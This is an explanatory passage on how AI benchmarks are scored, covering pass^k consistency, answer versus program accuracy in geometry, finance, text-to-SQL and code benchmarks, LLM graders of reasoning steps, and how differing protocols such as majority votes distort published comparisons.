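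Each model answered every question six times. The main score, family pass^4, is the probability that four attempts at each of a family's four questions, 16 in all, are all correct. For each question, the scorer computes C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where c is the number of correct answers, then multiplies the four results to get the family's score. One wrong answer cuts a question's factor to 1/3, and two cut it to 1/15.

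| Model | One attempt | Four of four on the same question | All 16 across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Average of the five | 96.9 | 95.5 | 85.8 |

Repeating the same question four times lowers these models' scores by 1.4 points on average. Most of the remaining drop to 85.8% comes from asking four questions instead of one, because errors on separate questions add up. A model that gets 96.9% of questions right, with independent errors, would answer all four questions in a family correctly 88% of the time, even with a single attempt at each.

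Kelly and colleagues also report a family pass@4 of 98.5% to 100% for every model, and conclude that top models rarely lack the ability to solve these tasks. That score needs only one success in 16 attempts across four questions, so a model can fail three of the questions every time and still get full credit. Their error breakdown is evidence against the conclusion, since about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts. The other half came from varying answers.

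The questions are also harder for models than everyday ones. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, though they collected the questions before 16 of the 18 models came out. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. If they did equally well on the variants and their mistakes were independent, they would get a whole family right about 68% of the time with one attempt at each question. The study didn't test people on whole families, so the human equivalent of 85.8% is unknown.

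Requiring 16 successes makes the score sensitive to any kind of failure, including grading errors and refusals. A grader that wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers would limit a perfect model's score to about 85%. Grading errors probably had little effect in this study, because a second model found that only about 0.3% of all attempts were marked wrong when the answer might be defensible. Refusals had a larger effect. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer on 1.6% of attempts, and counting those as correct would raise its family pass^4 from 63.0% to 67.4%.

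### Consistency in agents

Agents take many steps per task, so small differences early in an attempt can lead to different outcomes. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%, so the outcome varied between runs on roughly 42% of tasks. As in the original pass^k, each run repeated the same task.

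Randomness in sampling explains only part of this. Removing it raised pass^3 for two smaller models, from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, but lowered it for a third, from 22.2% to 16.6%. Some of the failures that pass^k counts as unreliability come from ambiguous benchmark instructions, since an agent can read a task in a sensible way that the scoring script does not accept. Rewriting the instructions to state the success criteria raised the GPT-5 agent's pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6%.

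A stronger model can improve mainly by solving the same cases more consistently. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on diagnosing the root causes of failures, with three passes each. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some passes and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. One method's score with Luna ranged from 62% to 76% between passes, enough to reverse a comparison based on a single pass.

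Other studies use "consistency" or "reliability" for measures other than success on every attempt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times per task and measured outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that fails every time scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. With five runs, the formula also overestimates consistency on average, so an agent that succeeds half the time averages 0.2 instead of 0. They found low outcome consistency in all models and only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of releases. The overall reliability score also includes robustness to reworded instructions and how well an agent predicts its own failures, so it cannot be compared with pass^k.

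Khanal and colleagues tested ten models with public weights on 396 tasks of different lengths, with three repeats. They define pass^k, but their "reliability rank" is based on pass@1 on the longest tasks. Average pass@1 fell from 76% on tasks that take people up to five minutes to 52% on tasks that take two hours or more. This drop shows that long tasks are harder, but it doesn't show that outcomes vary more. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, also uses "reliability" for a probability of success, in this case the chance of getting each step right. The mathematics resembles pass^k, with steps in place of attempts.

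Even a study that follows the original definition has to decide what counts as a pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026) scores each attempt from 0 to 1 and counts scores of 0.75 or more as passes. Using a threshold of 0.70 or 0.80 instead hardly changed the pass^3 ranking of the agents, with a rank correlation of at least 0.89, but raising it to 0.90 lowered the correlation to 0.74. When attempts can earn partial credit, a pass^k score should therefore be reported with its threshold as well as k.

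### When all-of-k is too strict

Pass^k suits tasks where every failure matters. If a user can easily detect a failure and try again without harm, the relevant figure is the chance of success within a few attempts. A solver with p = 0.9 has a pass^8 of 0.43, but it succeeds 99.9% of the time if failures are reliably detected and it gets up to three attempts.

Retries can also be part of the system under test. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allowed agents up to five retries and told them only whether an attempt had failed. Pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 55.7% for the GPT-5 agent and from 35.7% to 49.6% for an agent based on Kimi 2.5. However, the feedback came from the benchmark's own scoring, which users do not have.

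Checking and retrying works less well when a failed attempt has consequences, such as a refund paid to the wrong customer. Milletarì and Kundu point out that retries can also be undesirable for long tasks that use a lot of time and computation. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the reliability an agent needs depends on how autonomously it acts. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

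A larger k also makes the score stricter. At p = 0.99, pass^8 is 0.92 but pass^100 is 0.37, and with unlimited attempts only problems that the solver never fails would count. For a scorer who can tolerate one failure in 20, Cover@0.95 is a better choice than a large k because it sets that tolerance directly.

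## Answer accuracy and program accuracy

Most of the scores so far judge a solver by its answer. Answer accuracy, sometimes called execution accuracy, checks only the final value or, for code, the observed behaviour. Program accuracy checks whether the solver's program matches a reference program, usually written by a human annotator. Answer accuracy can give credit to a wrong method that happens to reach the right value (a false positive), while program accuracy can reject a sound method that differs from the reference (a false negative).

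### Where the two scores disagree

For the triangle with legs 6 and 8, the reference program for the hypotenuse is PythagoreanAdd(6, 8). A script that compares programs as text rejects PythagoreanAdd(8, 6), even though the order of the legs doesn't matter. A script that checks only the answer accepts a program that adds half of 8 to 6, because the result is also 10. With legs 5 and 12, the same rule would give 11 instead of 13.

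| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program matches the reference | PythagoreanAdd(6, 8) = 10. Both scores give credit. | Possible only if the benchmark or the executor is at fault, for example through a misprint in the answer key. |
| Program does not match | PythagoreanAdd(8, 6) = 10, which is sound, and 6 + 8/2 = 10, which is not. Only answer accuracy gives credit. | PythagoreanMinus(8, 6) = 5.29. Neither score gives credit. |

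When the answer is right but the program does not match the reference, the solver may have found a valid alternative or made a lucky error. Neither score distinguishes these cases. If the reference programs and answers are correct, however, a matching program is sound and a sound program gives the right answer, so the share of problems solved by a sound method lies between program accuracy and answer accuracy.

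### PGPSNet's programs

Zhang and colleagues scored PGPSNet at both levels on the 589 Geometry3K test problems. They also scored weaker versions, including one without pre-training and one without pre-training or data augmentation. Data augmentation creates extra training problems, for example by relabelling the points in a diagram.

| Version | Completion: answer | Completion: program | Choice: answer | Choice: program | Top-3: answer | Top-3: program |
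|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solver | 65.0 | 62.8 | 77.9 | 72.4 | 80.7 | 78.2 |
| No pre-training | 38.4 | 34.8 | 61.7 | 54.2 | 64.8 | 59.2 |
| No pre-training or augmentation | 32.5 | 27.2 | 52.2 | 47.3 | 57.6 | 53.1 |

For the full solver, the gap between answer accuracy and program accuracy is 2.2 percentage points on completion, 5.5 on choice and 2.5 on top-3, or about 13, 32 and 15 problems. The gap is widest on choice in five of the six versions tested.

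Guessing is the most likely reason, since a random guess can pick the right option but cannot produce a program that matches the reference. Guessing therefore cannot explain why program accuracy is 9.6 points higher on choice than on completion. On about 57 problems, the scorer must have passed over the first working program and used a later one that matched the reference. This supports the earlier inference that the scorer skips values missing from the options before it guesses.

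Answer accuracy rose by more, 12.9 points or about 76 problems, so the switch to choice scoring added about 19 right answers without matching programs. Lucky guesses could account for all 19 if the solver guessed on about 76 problems, or 13% of the test set. That is plausible, since one GeoQA solver returned no result on 13.5% of its problems at the same beam width. Some of the 19 may instead come from faulty programs whose value happened to equal the right option.

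The version without pre-training or augmentation does not quite fit this account. Its gap is 5.3 points on completion and 4.9 on choice, although any problem answered correctly on completion with an unmatched program should also be answered correctly on choice. The discrepancy amounts to only about two problems, so a small difference in how the scripts compare values could explain it.

The gap between answer accuracy and program accuracy stays small at top-3 because the solver has three chances to match the reference program. If its highest-ranked program is a valid alternative, the reference program may still be second or third.

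Zhang and colleagues warn that program scores often understate a solver's real performance, because steps can come in a different order and a problem can have several solutions. They repeat the point in their 2024 paper on PGPSNet-v2, where program accuracy was 2% to 5% below answer accuracy throughout, with 70.8% against 72.8% for the best version. Their explanation is plausible, but some of the unmatched programs could also be wrong and reach the right answer by luck. Checking this would require reading those programs or running them on other numbers.

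The six versions of PGPSNet rank in the same order on answer accuracy and on program accuracy under each of the three protocols. But a solver trained on other data would be at a disadvantage on program accuracy, because it would not have learned the annotators' way of writing solutions.

### Questions about financial reports

*FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports both scores for questions about company earnings reports. Finance professionals wrote the 8,281 questions, each with a short program that calculates the answer. The programs use ten operations, such as subtraction, division and the average of a table row. The researchers added program accuracy because people who use financial analysis need to see how a figure was calculated.

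Their program check is less strict than comparing the programs as text. It replaces the numbers in both programs with symbols and tests whether the resulting expressions are mathematically equivalent. For example, two programs that calculate (a₁ + a₂) − (a₃ + a₄) match even if they calculate the two sums in a different order. The check can still reject a valid program that uses different numbers, such as one that adds up the rows of a table when the reference program uses the printed total.

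| | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best solver | 61.24 | 58.86 | 2.38 |
| Best solver, given the relevant facts | 70.00 | 68.76 | 1.24 |
| Finance experts | 91.16 | 87.49 | 3.67 |
| Crowd workers without financial training | 50.68 | 48.17 | 2.51 |

The experts have the widest gap between answer accuracy and program accuracy, about seven of the 200 questions they answered. They are unlikely to reach right answers by luck more often than the others, so their gap probably comes mostly from valid alternative programs. A solver as good as the experts would also lose points on program accuracy for reasoning that a financial analyst would accept.

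Chen and colleagues analyse an error in which the solver's program is wrong but gives the right answer by luck. The question asks for the percentage change in the total value of a company's non-vested shares (shares that employees have not yet fully earned). The company had 762 shares of this kind in 2009 and 713 in 2010, at an average value of 42 in both years. The reference program multiplies shares by value for each year and compares the totals, while the solver's program compares only the numbers of shares. Both give a fall of 6.4% because the value per share did not change. If the average value had been 45 in 2010, the total would have risen by 0.3%, but the solver's program would still have given a fall of 6.4%.

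### Database queries

The same trade-off has shaped the scoring of text-to-SQL systems, which translate questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. An annotator supplies a reference query, called the gold query, and the scorer has to decide whether the system's query is equivalent, meaning that it returns the same result on every possible database. No algorithm can decide this in general.

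*Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) compares the practical substitutes. Exact match, which requires the same query text, is too strict because "age at least 34" and "age above 33" select the same people when ages are whole numbers. Running both queries on one database is too loose because "age above 34" gives the same result as "age at least 34" if nobody in the database is exactly 34.

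Their alternative, test-suite accuracy, runs both queries on several databases chosen to expose differences between them. To build a suite, the researchers make near copies of the gold query by changing one detail at a time, such as a number, a comparison sign or a column name. They then generate random databases and keep those on which a near copy gives a different result from the gold query. A suite that catches these small changes is likely to catch a system's mistakes too.

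Zhong and colleagues tested this on Spider, a benchmark with 1,034 development questions about 20 databases. Each gold query had 94 near copies on average. A single database failed to distinguish 5% of them from the gold query, while 1,000 random databases distinguished more than 99%. The researchers also checked by hand 100 queries on which their method disagreed with Spider's official score, and their method was right every time.

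The official score was exact set match, which splits the predicted and reference queries into clauses and requires the two sets of clauses to be the same. Across 21 submitted systems, it wrongly rejected 2.5% of queries on average and 8.1% in the worst case. It undervalued one system with a test-suite accuracy of 61% by eight points and ranked five less accurate systems above it. It also became less reliable as queries grew more complex, so its errors would have increased as systems improved.

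Researchers have since mostly moved to execution accuracy on a single database. *SALUS* (2026) reports that leading systems now score above 80% on BIRD and above 90% on Spider 2.0, the two main successors to Spider. It adds that these scores depend on the gold queries being correct.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He et al., 2025) measured how much credit systems get for queries whose results match the gold query's only by coincidence on a single database. Its software translates the system's query and the gold query into logical constraints, then uses a solver to search for a small database, with a set maximum number of rows per table, on which the two give different results. Applying this check to ten systems on BIRD lowered their accuracy by 11.3% to 14.2% and substantially changed their ranking.

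However, many of the rejected queries were not wrong. One question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The gold query fails to exclude borderline results, but it still returns the right date on BIRD's database. All ten systems wrote a query that is not equivalent to it. Another question asks how many male patients fit a description. The gold query counts a patient once for each examination, while one system's query counts each patient once, and the wording allows either reading. Klopfenstein and colleagues found that when the gold query and a system's query disagreed, the gold query was often the incorrect one. The stricter check therefore removes false positives but adds false negatives where the gold query is faulty.

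In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had SQL experts check the references directly, with help from an AI agent that flagged suspicious cases. The experts found errors in 52.8% of the 498 distinct examples in a subset of BIRD and in 62.8% of the 121 examples they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0. In one example, the annotator had swapped latitude and longitude, and in another, the annotator had counted kindergarten pupils for a question about grades 1 to 12. The error rates include ambiguous questions, so they depend partly on judgement. An earlier audit of the same BIRD subset found errors in 32.3%. Jin and colleagues audited a version of Spider 2.0 from before its maintainers updated the gold queries in October 2025.

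To see whether the errors mattered, Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and re-ran 16 systems. Scores changed by between −7% and +31% relative to their original values, and systems moved by up to nine places in either direction. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. Chance alone can move a system several places on 100 questions, but most of the change came from the corrections. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on BIRD's full development set, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected sample.

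Faulty reference queries can make answer accuracy reject correct queries as well as accept wrong ones. They also make very high scores hard to interpret. A system can score above 80% on such a benchmark because many of the faulty references still return the right rows on the test database, or because the system has learned the annotators' habits. In the second case, a higher score could mean worse answers for users.

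### Code and its tests

Unit tests check a program's behaviour, so a pass rate on unit tests is a form of answer accuracy. A wrong program can pass a weak test suite, just as a wrong query can return the right result on a single test database. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval, the benchmark used for the original Codex scores. When they re-scored 26 models, pass@k fell by up to 28.9%. Two open models that had trailed ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it on the new ones.

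SWE-bench uses real issues from software projects and counts a proposed fix, or patch, as correct if it passes a selected set of the project's tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems screened by people. They found that 7.8% of the patches were counted as correct even though they failed the developers' full test suite. Of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' own fix. Different behavior is not necessarily wrong, but they confirmed by manual inspection that 28.6% of the differing patches were certainly wrong. Altogether, they estimated that weak tests had inflated the success rates by 6.2 percentage points.

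Tests can also be too strict. In 2026, OpenAI audited 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, choosing problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions, for example by requiring a particular function name that the issue never mentioned. Because OpenAI picked hard problems, that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but it implies that at least 16% of all the problems had such tests. Tests that depend on details of the developers' implementation partly measure program accuracy, because they check whether a patch resembles the reference, even though they run the code.

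### Written reasoning

When a language model writes its solution in prose, there is no program to compare with the reference, but a grader can check each step. Process accuracy, or whole-solution accuracy, counts a problem as solved only if the final answer and every step are correct. It serves the same purpose as program accuracy, but a good grader does not penalise a valid method for differing from the reference.

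The most direct evidence on geometry comes from the human evaluation of AutoGPS, a solver that combines a language model with a symbolic engine. Ping and colleagues took 100 problems that AutoGPS and three general models had all answered correctly, so every system had an answer accuracy of 100%. Human experts who read the solutions found logical flaws in 29% to 33% of those from the general models and in 1% of those from AutoGPS. Problems that all four systems can solve are probably easier than average, so the rate of flawed reasoning behind right answers may be higher on hard problems.

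Two benchmarks measure this on a larger scale with language models as graders. Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoLaux*, collected 2,186 geometry problems from Chinese high school entrance exams, with reference solutions averaging 6.5 steps, and tested 23 models. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, tested 29 models on IneqMath, which includes 200 olympiad-level test problems about inequalities. A proof has no single final answer to check, so they turned each proof problem into a question that has one. The model either finds the best constant for which an inequality holds or decides which relation holds between two expressions.

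The table gives results for some of the models. The last column is whole-solution accuracy divided by answer accuracy, which is the share of right answers that came with a sound solution.

| Benchmark | Model | Answer accuracy | Whole-solution accuracy | Right answers with a sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoLaux | o4-mini | 92.8 | 72.9 | 79% |
| GeoLaux | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2 | 77.8 | 85% |
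| GeoLaux | GPT-4o | 46.1 | 6.7 | 15% |
| IneqMath | Grok 3 mini | 71.5 | 6.0 | 8% |
| IneqMath | o4-mini | 65.0 | 15.5 | 24% |
| IneqMath | o1 | 62.5 | 8.0 | 13% |
| IneqMath | o3 | 37.0 | 21.0 | 57% |

Answer accuracy and whole-solution accuracy can rank the same models differently. On IneqMath, Grok 3 mini's answer accuracy is almost twice o3's, but its whole-solution accuracy is less than a third of o3's. Among the models evaluated on the full GeoLaux test, o4-mini has the highest answer accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest whole-solution accuracy. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures do not describe current systems.

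The gap is wider on IneqMath because a model can often find the best constant without proving anything. It may try a few values, find the extreme case where all the variables are equal, and state the result. Sheng and colleagues found that on average 85% of solutions had gaps in their logic and 60% drew a general conclusion from a few examples. Only 7% contained arithmetic errors.

The models were limited to 10,000 tokens per problem, which also affected some of these scores. With a higher limit, o3's whole-solution accuracy rose from 21% to about 31%. The accuracy of o1 stayed at 8% at limits from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens, so the limit does not explain its result.

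On GeoLaux, right answers with faulty reasoning were much more common in multiple-choice and proof problems than in free-answer problems. Fu and colleagues attribute the multiple-choice result to guessing. Proof problems already state the conclusion, so a model can end with the correct statement even if its reasoning is wrong, which makes answer accuracy a poor measure for them.

Olympiad proofs need a grader who reads the whole argument. For *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025), human experts marked several models' proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%, although some of these models did well on contests that ask only for a number. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad,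 which also marks complete written proofs.

### Errors made by the graders

A grader's small error rate per step adds up over a long solution. Fu and colleagues checked their grader, o4-mini, against human review of 1,000 solutions and found that it graded 99.6% of final answers and 97.2% of steps correctly. If its errors on different steps were independent, it would grade every step of a 6.5-step solution correctly about 83% of the time. A sound solution is marked as a failure if the grader wrongly rejects even one step.

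Grading errors matter most for the strongest models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions passed the step check in 85% of the cases where its answer was right. If all the grader's errors were false alarms, a model that always reasoned soundly would also score about 85%. The real effect is probably smaller, because the grader must have missed some mistakes and its errors may cluster in the same solutions. Still, the figures do not establish how often Gemini's reasoning was at fault. GPT-4o's pass rate of 15% is far too low for grading errors to explain. The grader, o4-mini, was also one of the models under test, so it could have favoured its own solutions.

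The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of model being tested. o4-mini's accuracy in grading each step fell to 94.9% without the reference solution. GPT-4o judged only 82.3% of steps correctly even with the reference, so it would misjudge at least one step in about 72% of 6.5-step solutions.

Sheng and colleagues first had one general model judge whole solutions, but its verdicts agreed poorly with human labels. They then divided the task among five judges. One checks the final answer, and the others look for conclusions drawn from a few examples, gaps in logic, improper rounding and arithmetic errors. On 80 human-labelled solutions, the judge for logical gaps was right 96% of the time, and the arithmetic judge 71%.

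The main result holds even though the arithmetic judge is weak. That judge rejected only about 7% of solutions, so removing it would raise a model's whole-solution accuracy by at most a few points. If it missed errors, the true scores are even lower. Most of the drop comes from the judge for logical gaps, which makes mistakes too rarely to explain a fall from 71.5% to 6.0%.

Petrov and colleagues found much larger errors when they asked language models to grade the olympiad proofs. The models gave up to 20 times as many points as the human graders. A model that compares final answers perfectly may still be unable to judge a proof, so a proof grader needs to be tested on the kind of solution it will grade.

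### Normalising programs

A scorer can reduce the false negatives of program accuracy by rewriting programs into a standard form before comparing them. The PGPS9K annotators followed three conventions:

- **Interchangeable quantities:** These follow a fixed order. Unknowns written as letters come first, then results of earlier steps, then numbers from the problem and finally constants. Quantities of the same kind follow the order of their index.
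- **Order of steps:** Problems of the same type use the same order of steps.
- **Several methods:** The reference is the method with the shortest program.

With the first convention, the reference for the triangle always lists the legs in the same order, and a solver trained on these annotations learns to do the same. A scorer could also sort the quantities in the solver's output, which would give credit to PythagoreanAdd(8, 6) even if the solver had never seen the convention. Sorting does not help when the solver uses a different method, such as finding an angle and then using its sine.

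FinQA's symbolic check removes more false negatives because algebra software can recognise many rearrangements without a list of conventions. It can also produce false positives. If the software gives equal numbers the same symbol, it may treat the shortcut in the share example as equivalent, since the two values of 42 would cancel.

### Testing on changed inputs

Running a program on other numbers addresses both kinds of error. If the solver's program and the reference agree on many different right triangles, they almost certainly calculate the same thing, even if their text differs. The program that adds half of one leg to the other fails when the legs are 5 and 12. HumanEval+ and test-suite accuracy both work this way. Zhong and colleagues also use near copies of the reference program to check the test inputs, since the tests are too weak if a deliberately damaged copy passes all of them.

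The method only works on a program whose inputs the scorer can change, so it cannot test an answer given as a single number or a page of prose. Asking a language model the question again with new numbers tests whether it can solve that version too, but it may use a different approach the second time.

Testing a program on changed inputs can also reject a sound solution that depends on the original numbers. Given a right triangle with legs 6 and 8, a solver may notice that these are twice 3 and 4 and conclude that the hypotenuse is twice 5. This is correct, but a program that multiplies 5 by 2 would fail on most other right triangles. A scorer has to decide whether the task is to solve one problem or to find a general rule. Text-to-SQL users need a general rule because they will run the same query as their data changes.

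### Formal proof

Formal methods give a guarantee instead of testing a sample of inputs. Klopfenstein and colleagues search for a database on which two queries return different results. If the search finds none, it can prove that the queries agree on every database up to the chosen size, though they could still differ on a larger one. The search covers only part of SQL, and the researchers had to extend an existing tool to handle dates and text, which are common in benchmark questions.

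The proof checkers described earlier provide such a guarantee for theorems. The symbolic engine in AutoGPS does something similar for geometry, because every step must apply a stated theorem to facts the engine has already established. The language model can still mistranslate the problem, for example by misreading the diagram, and the engine can then apply valid steps to the wrong figure. The answer will usually be wrong too, so answer accuracy and a formal check complement each other.

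For queries and programs, a formal comparison shows only whether two pieces of code agree. When they differ, a person has to decide which one answers the question. These disagreements are also an easy way to find errors in a benchmark, as with the protein question. It makes sense to check the reference first when ten different systems all disagree with it.

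## Comparing scores from different protocols and reporting new ones

A results table gives one score per solver, but the scores often come from different protocols. One solver may have had ten attempts at each problem and another only one. In several published tables, this difference could account for much of the gap in scores.

### Seven questions to ask

A reader can find most mismatches by asking the same questions about every row, in this order:

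1. How many attempts did the solver have at each problem, and was one success enough?
2. If it produced several candidates, what rule picked the answer, and did that rule use the reference answer?
3. Did the solver or the scoring script use the answer options?
4. What happened when there was no usable answer? The script may count the problem as wrong, guess an option or leave the problem out.
5. How did the scorer decide whether an answer was correct?
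6. What inputs, tools and computing budget did the solver have?
7. How many problems and how many runs does the score come from?

The first four answers establish what kind of score it is, regardless of the column heading. For example, *GeoX* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a solver of the same name that writes geometry programs. Its table for GeoQA lists NGS at 46.3% under "Top-1" and SCA-GPS at 64.1% under "Top-10". The 46.3% is NGS's score with a beam width of one. The 64.1% is SCA-GPS's choice accuracy with ten programs, which cannot exceed its real top-10 accuracy.

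The answers to the fifth and sixth questions show whether two scores of the same kind are comparable. A difference in inputs alone can change a score substantially. PGPSNet's published scores relied on diagram descriptions written by people. When Xia and colleagues retested PGPSNet without these descriptions, its completion score on Geometry3K fell from 65.0 to 48.1.

Tools and computing budget matter as much. Scientific American reported three scores for xAI's Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects: 25.4% without tools, 38.6% with tools, and 44.4% for the Heavy version, which cost $300 a month instead of $30. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, the Heavy version runs several agents in parallel and compares their outputs before it answers, so a single reply is already a selection among several attempts. When a company does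 not disclose the number of attempts, the cost per problem is a rough guide to it.

Several of these factors can change at once. OpenAI first reported that its o3 model scored more than 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI later measured about 10%. Crouse (2025) described the discrepancy in *OpenAI's o3*. The two tests used different versions of the model and different sets of problems, so the gap cannot be attributed to a single cause.

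### One free answer beside ten filtered candidates

*Learning to Solve Geometry Problems via Simulating Human Dual-Reasoning Process* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares its solver, DualGeoSolver, with general language models on GeoQA. DualGeoSolver scored 65.2% and GPT-4 scored 26.4%. DualGeoSolver wrote ten programs per problem, and the executor used the first whose value matched an option. GPT-4 gave one free-form answer and was not given the options or the diagram. GPT-4V, which was given the diagram, scored only 29.7%.

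The table below shows the share of problems with no result, which for the language models presumably means that the answer matched no option. The last column is the number of right answers divided by the number of answers that matched an option. The last row is a single-program score from the original GeoQA experiments.

| Solver | Right | Wrong | No result | Right among matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
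| GPT-4, text only | 26.4 | 17.0 | 56.6 | 61% |
| GPT-4V, text and diagram | 29.7 | 18.9 | 51.4 | 61% |
| DualGeoSolver, ten programs | 65.2 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 74% |
| NGS-Auxiliary, one program | 46.3 | 12.5 | 41.2 | 79% |

Among answers that matched an option, GPT-4 scored 61% and DualGeoSolver 74%, a much smaller gap than between their headline scores of 26.4% and 65.2%. Much of the headline gap therefore comes from how often each solver's answer matched an option, and DualGeoSolver had ten chances to match one.

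The smaller gap doesn't measure ability either, because a solver can raise its share of right answers among matches by answering only the easy problems. NGS-Auxiliary has a higher share than DualGeoSolver because it produces a matching value less often with one program.

The fairest available comparison is between one free answer from GPT-4V, which scores 29.7%, and one program from NGS-Auxiliary, which scores 46.3%. This reduces the specialised solver's lead from 36 points to 17. The gap also depends on the test, since Xia and colleagues measured 43.4% for GPT-4V on an English version of GeoQA with a different prompt.

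### Extra attempts and credit for guesses

When Ping and colleagues compared AutoGPS with language models, they counted a problem as solved by a language model if any of three independent attempts was right. This Pass@3 rule favours the language models, since a user would not know which of the three answers to trust. If AutoGPS had only one attempt, its lead over GPT-4o on Geometry3K (75.4 to 46.3 on completion) is, if anything, understated.

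The paper applies the rule to "all tasks involving MLLMs" (language models that can read images), and AutoGPS contains one. If AutoGPS also had three attempts, its comparison with the language models is even, but its comparison with LANS, a neural solver that gives one answer, favours AutoGPS.

In another experiment in the paper, a majority vote over five attempts solved 66.3% of Geometry3K and 67.2% of PGPS9K. Counting a problem as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded raised these figures to 68.2% and 70.0%. Using the answer key to pick among the attempts added only two or three points, probably because a temperature of 0.1 made the attempts similar. AutoGPS leads LANS by 4.1 points on Geometry3K and 9.2 on PGPS9K, so extra attempts could explain much of the first lead but not of the second.

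In the same experiment, a third method sent AutoGPS's errors back to the language model for correction, for up to five rounds. It gave a single final answer and reached 71.2% on Geometry3K, compared with 68.2% when a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. This difference in scoring puts the method that Ping and colleagues prefer at a disadvantage, which strengthens their conclusion.

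Pass@3 can inflate choice scores much more than completion scores, because someone who guesses blindly among four options three times is right at least once 58% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's choice score of 67.6 on Geometry3K is 11 points above the ceiling for one guess per problem but below the ceiling of 75.5 for three independent guesses. Luck could therefore explain a gain that otherwise looks like skilful use of the options. The three attempts probably inflated scores by less than independent guesses would have. G-LLaVA, a language model trained for geometry, solved almost nothing without options and scored 29.0 with them, close to the 25% expected from one guess, so its three attempts must nearly always have agreed.

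Xia and colleagues wanted to compare their solver, GeoX, with language models that always pick an option, so they assumed that GeoX would guess at random among the four options whenever its solution failed. This raised its GeoQA score from 54.9% to 67.4%, just ahead of the models EAGLE (67.1%) and MAVIS (66.7%).

Some adjustment is fair, because the other models' scores already include lucky guesses. But guessing on every failure should give GeoX 54.9 + 45.1/4 = 66.2% on average, which is lower than both other models' scores. The published figure is about nine problems higher, which is within the range of luck for one round of guesses. Applying the standard correction for guessing to the other models' scores gives 56.1% for EAGLE and 55.6% for MAVIS, against 54.9% for GeoX. These scores are too close to rank the three models on 754 problems.

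Fallback rules also differ in the AutoGPS paper's table for GeoQA. AutoGPS, which scores 86.2%, picks the option nearest to its value, or a random one if it finds no value. NGS, SCA-GPS and DualGeoSolver report "no result" instead of guessing. Adding a quarter of DualGeoSolver's "no result" share would raise its score from 65.2% to about 68.3%, still far below AutoGPS.

### Votes and selected attempts beside single attempts

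In February 2025, xAI announced that its Grok 3 model had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a contest held a week earlier. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) labelled the result cons@64, which means the model's most common answer among 64 attempts was scored. An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing this result with an 86.6% score for OpenAI's o3-mini (high) that did not come from a 64-sample vote. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* lists the scores with and without voting.

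| Model | Single attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82.0 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6 | – |

With single attempts, o3-mini leads Grok 3 by 9.3 points. When Grok 3 gets 64 attempts and o3-mini gets one, Grok 3 leads by 6.7 points. The scoring rule also changes the order of xAI's models, since Grok 3 mini is ahead of Grok 3 on single attempts and behind it on votes. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, though those compared only OpenAI's own models.

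The 93.3% comes from a vote, so it still counts as completion accuracy, but for a system that makes 64 attempts at each problem. The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

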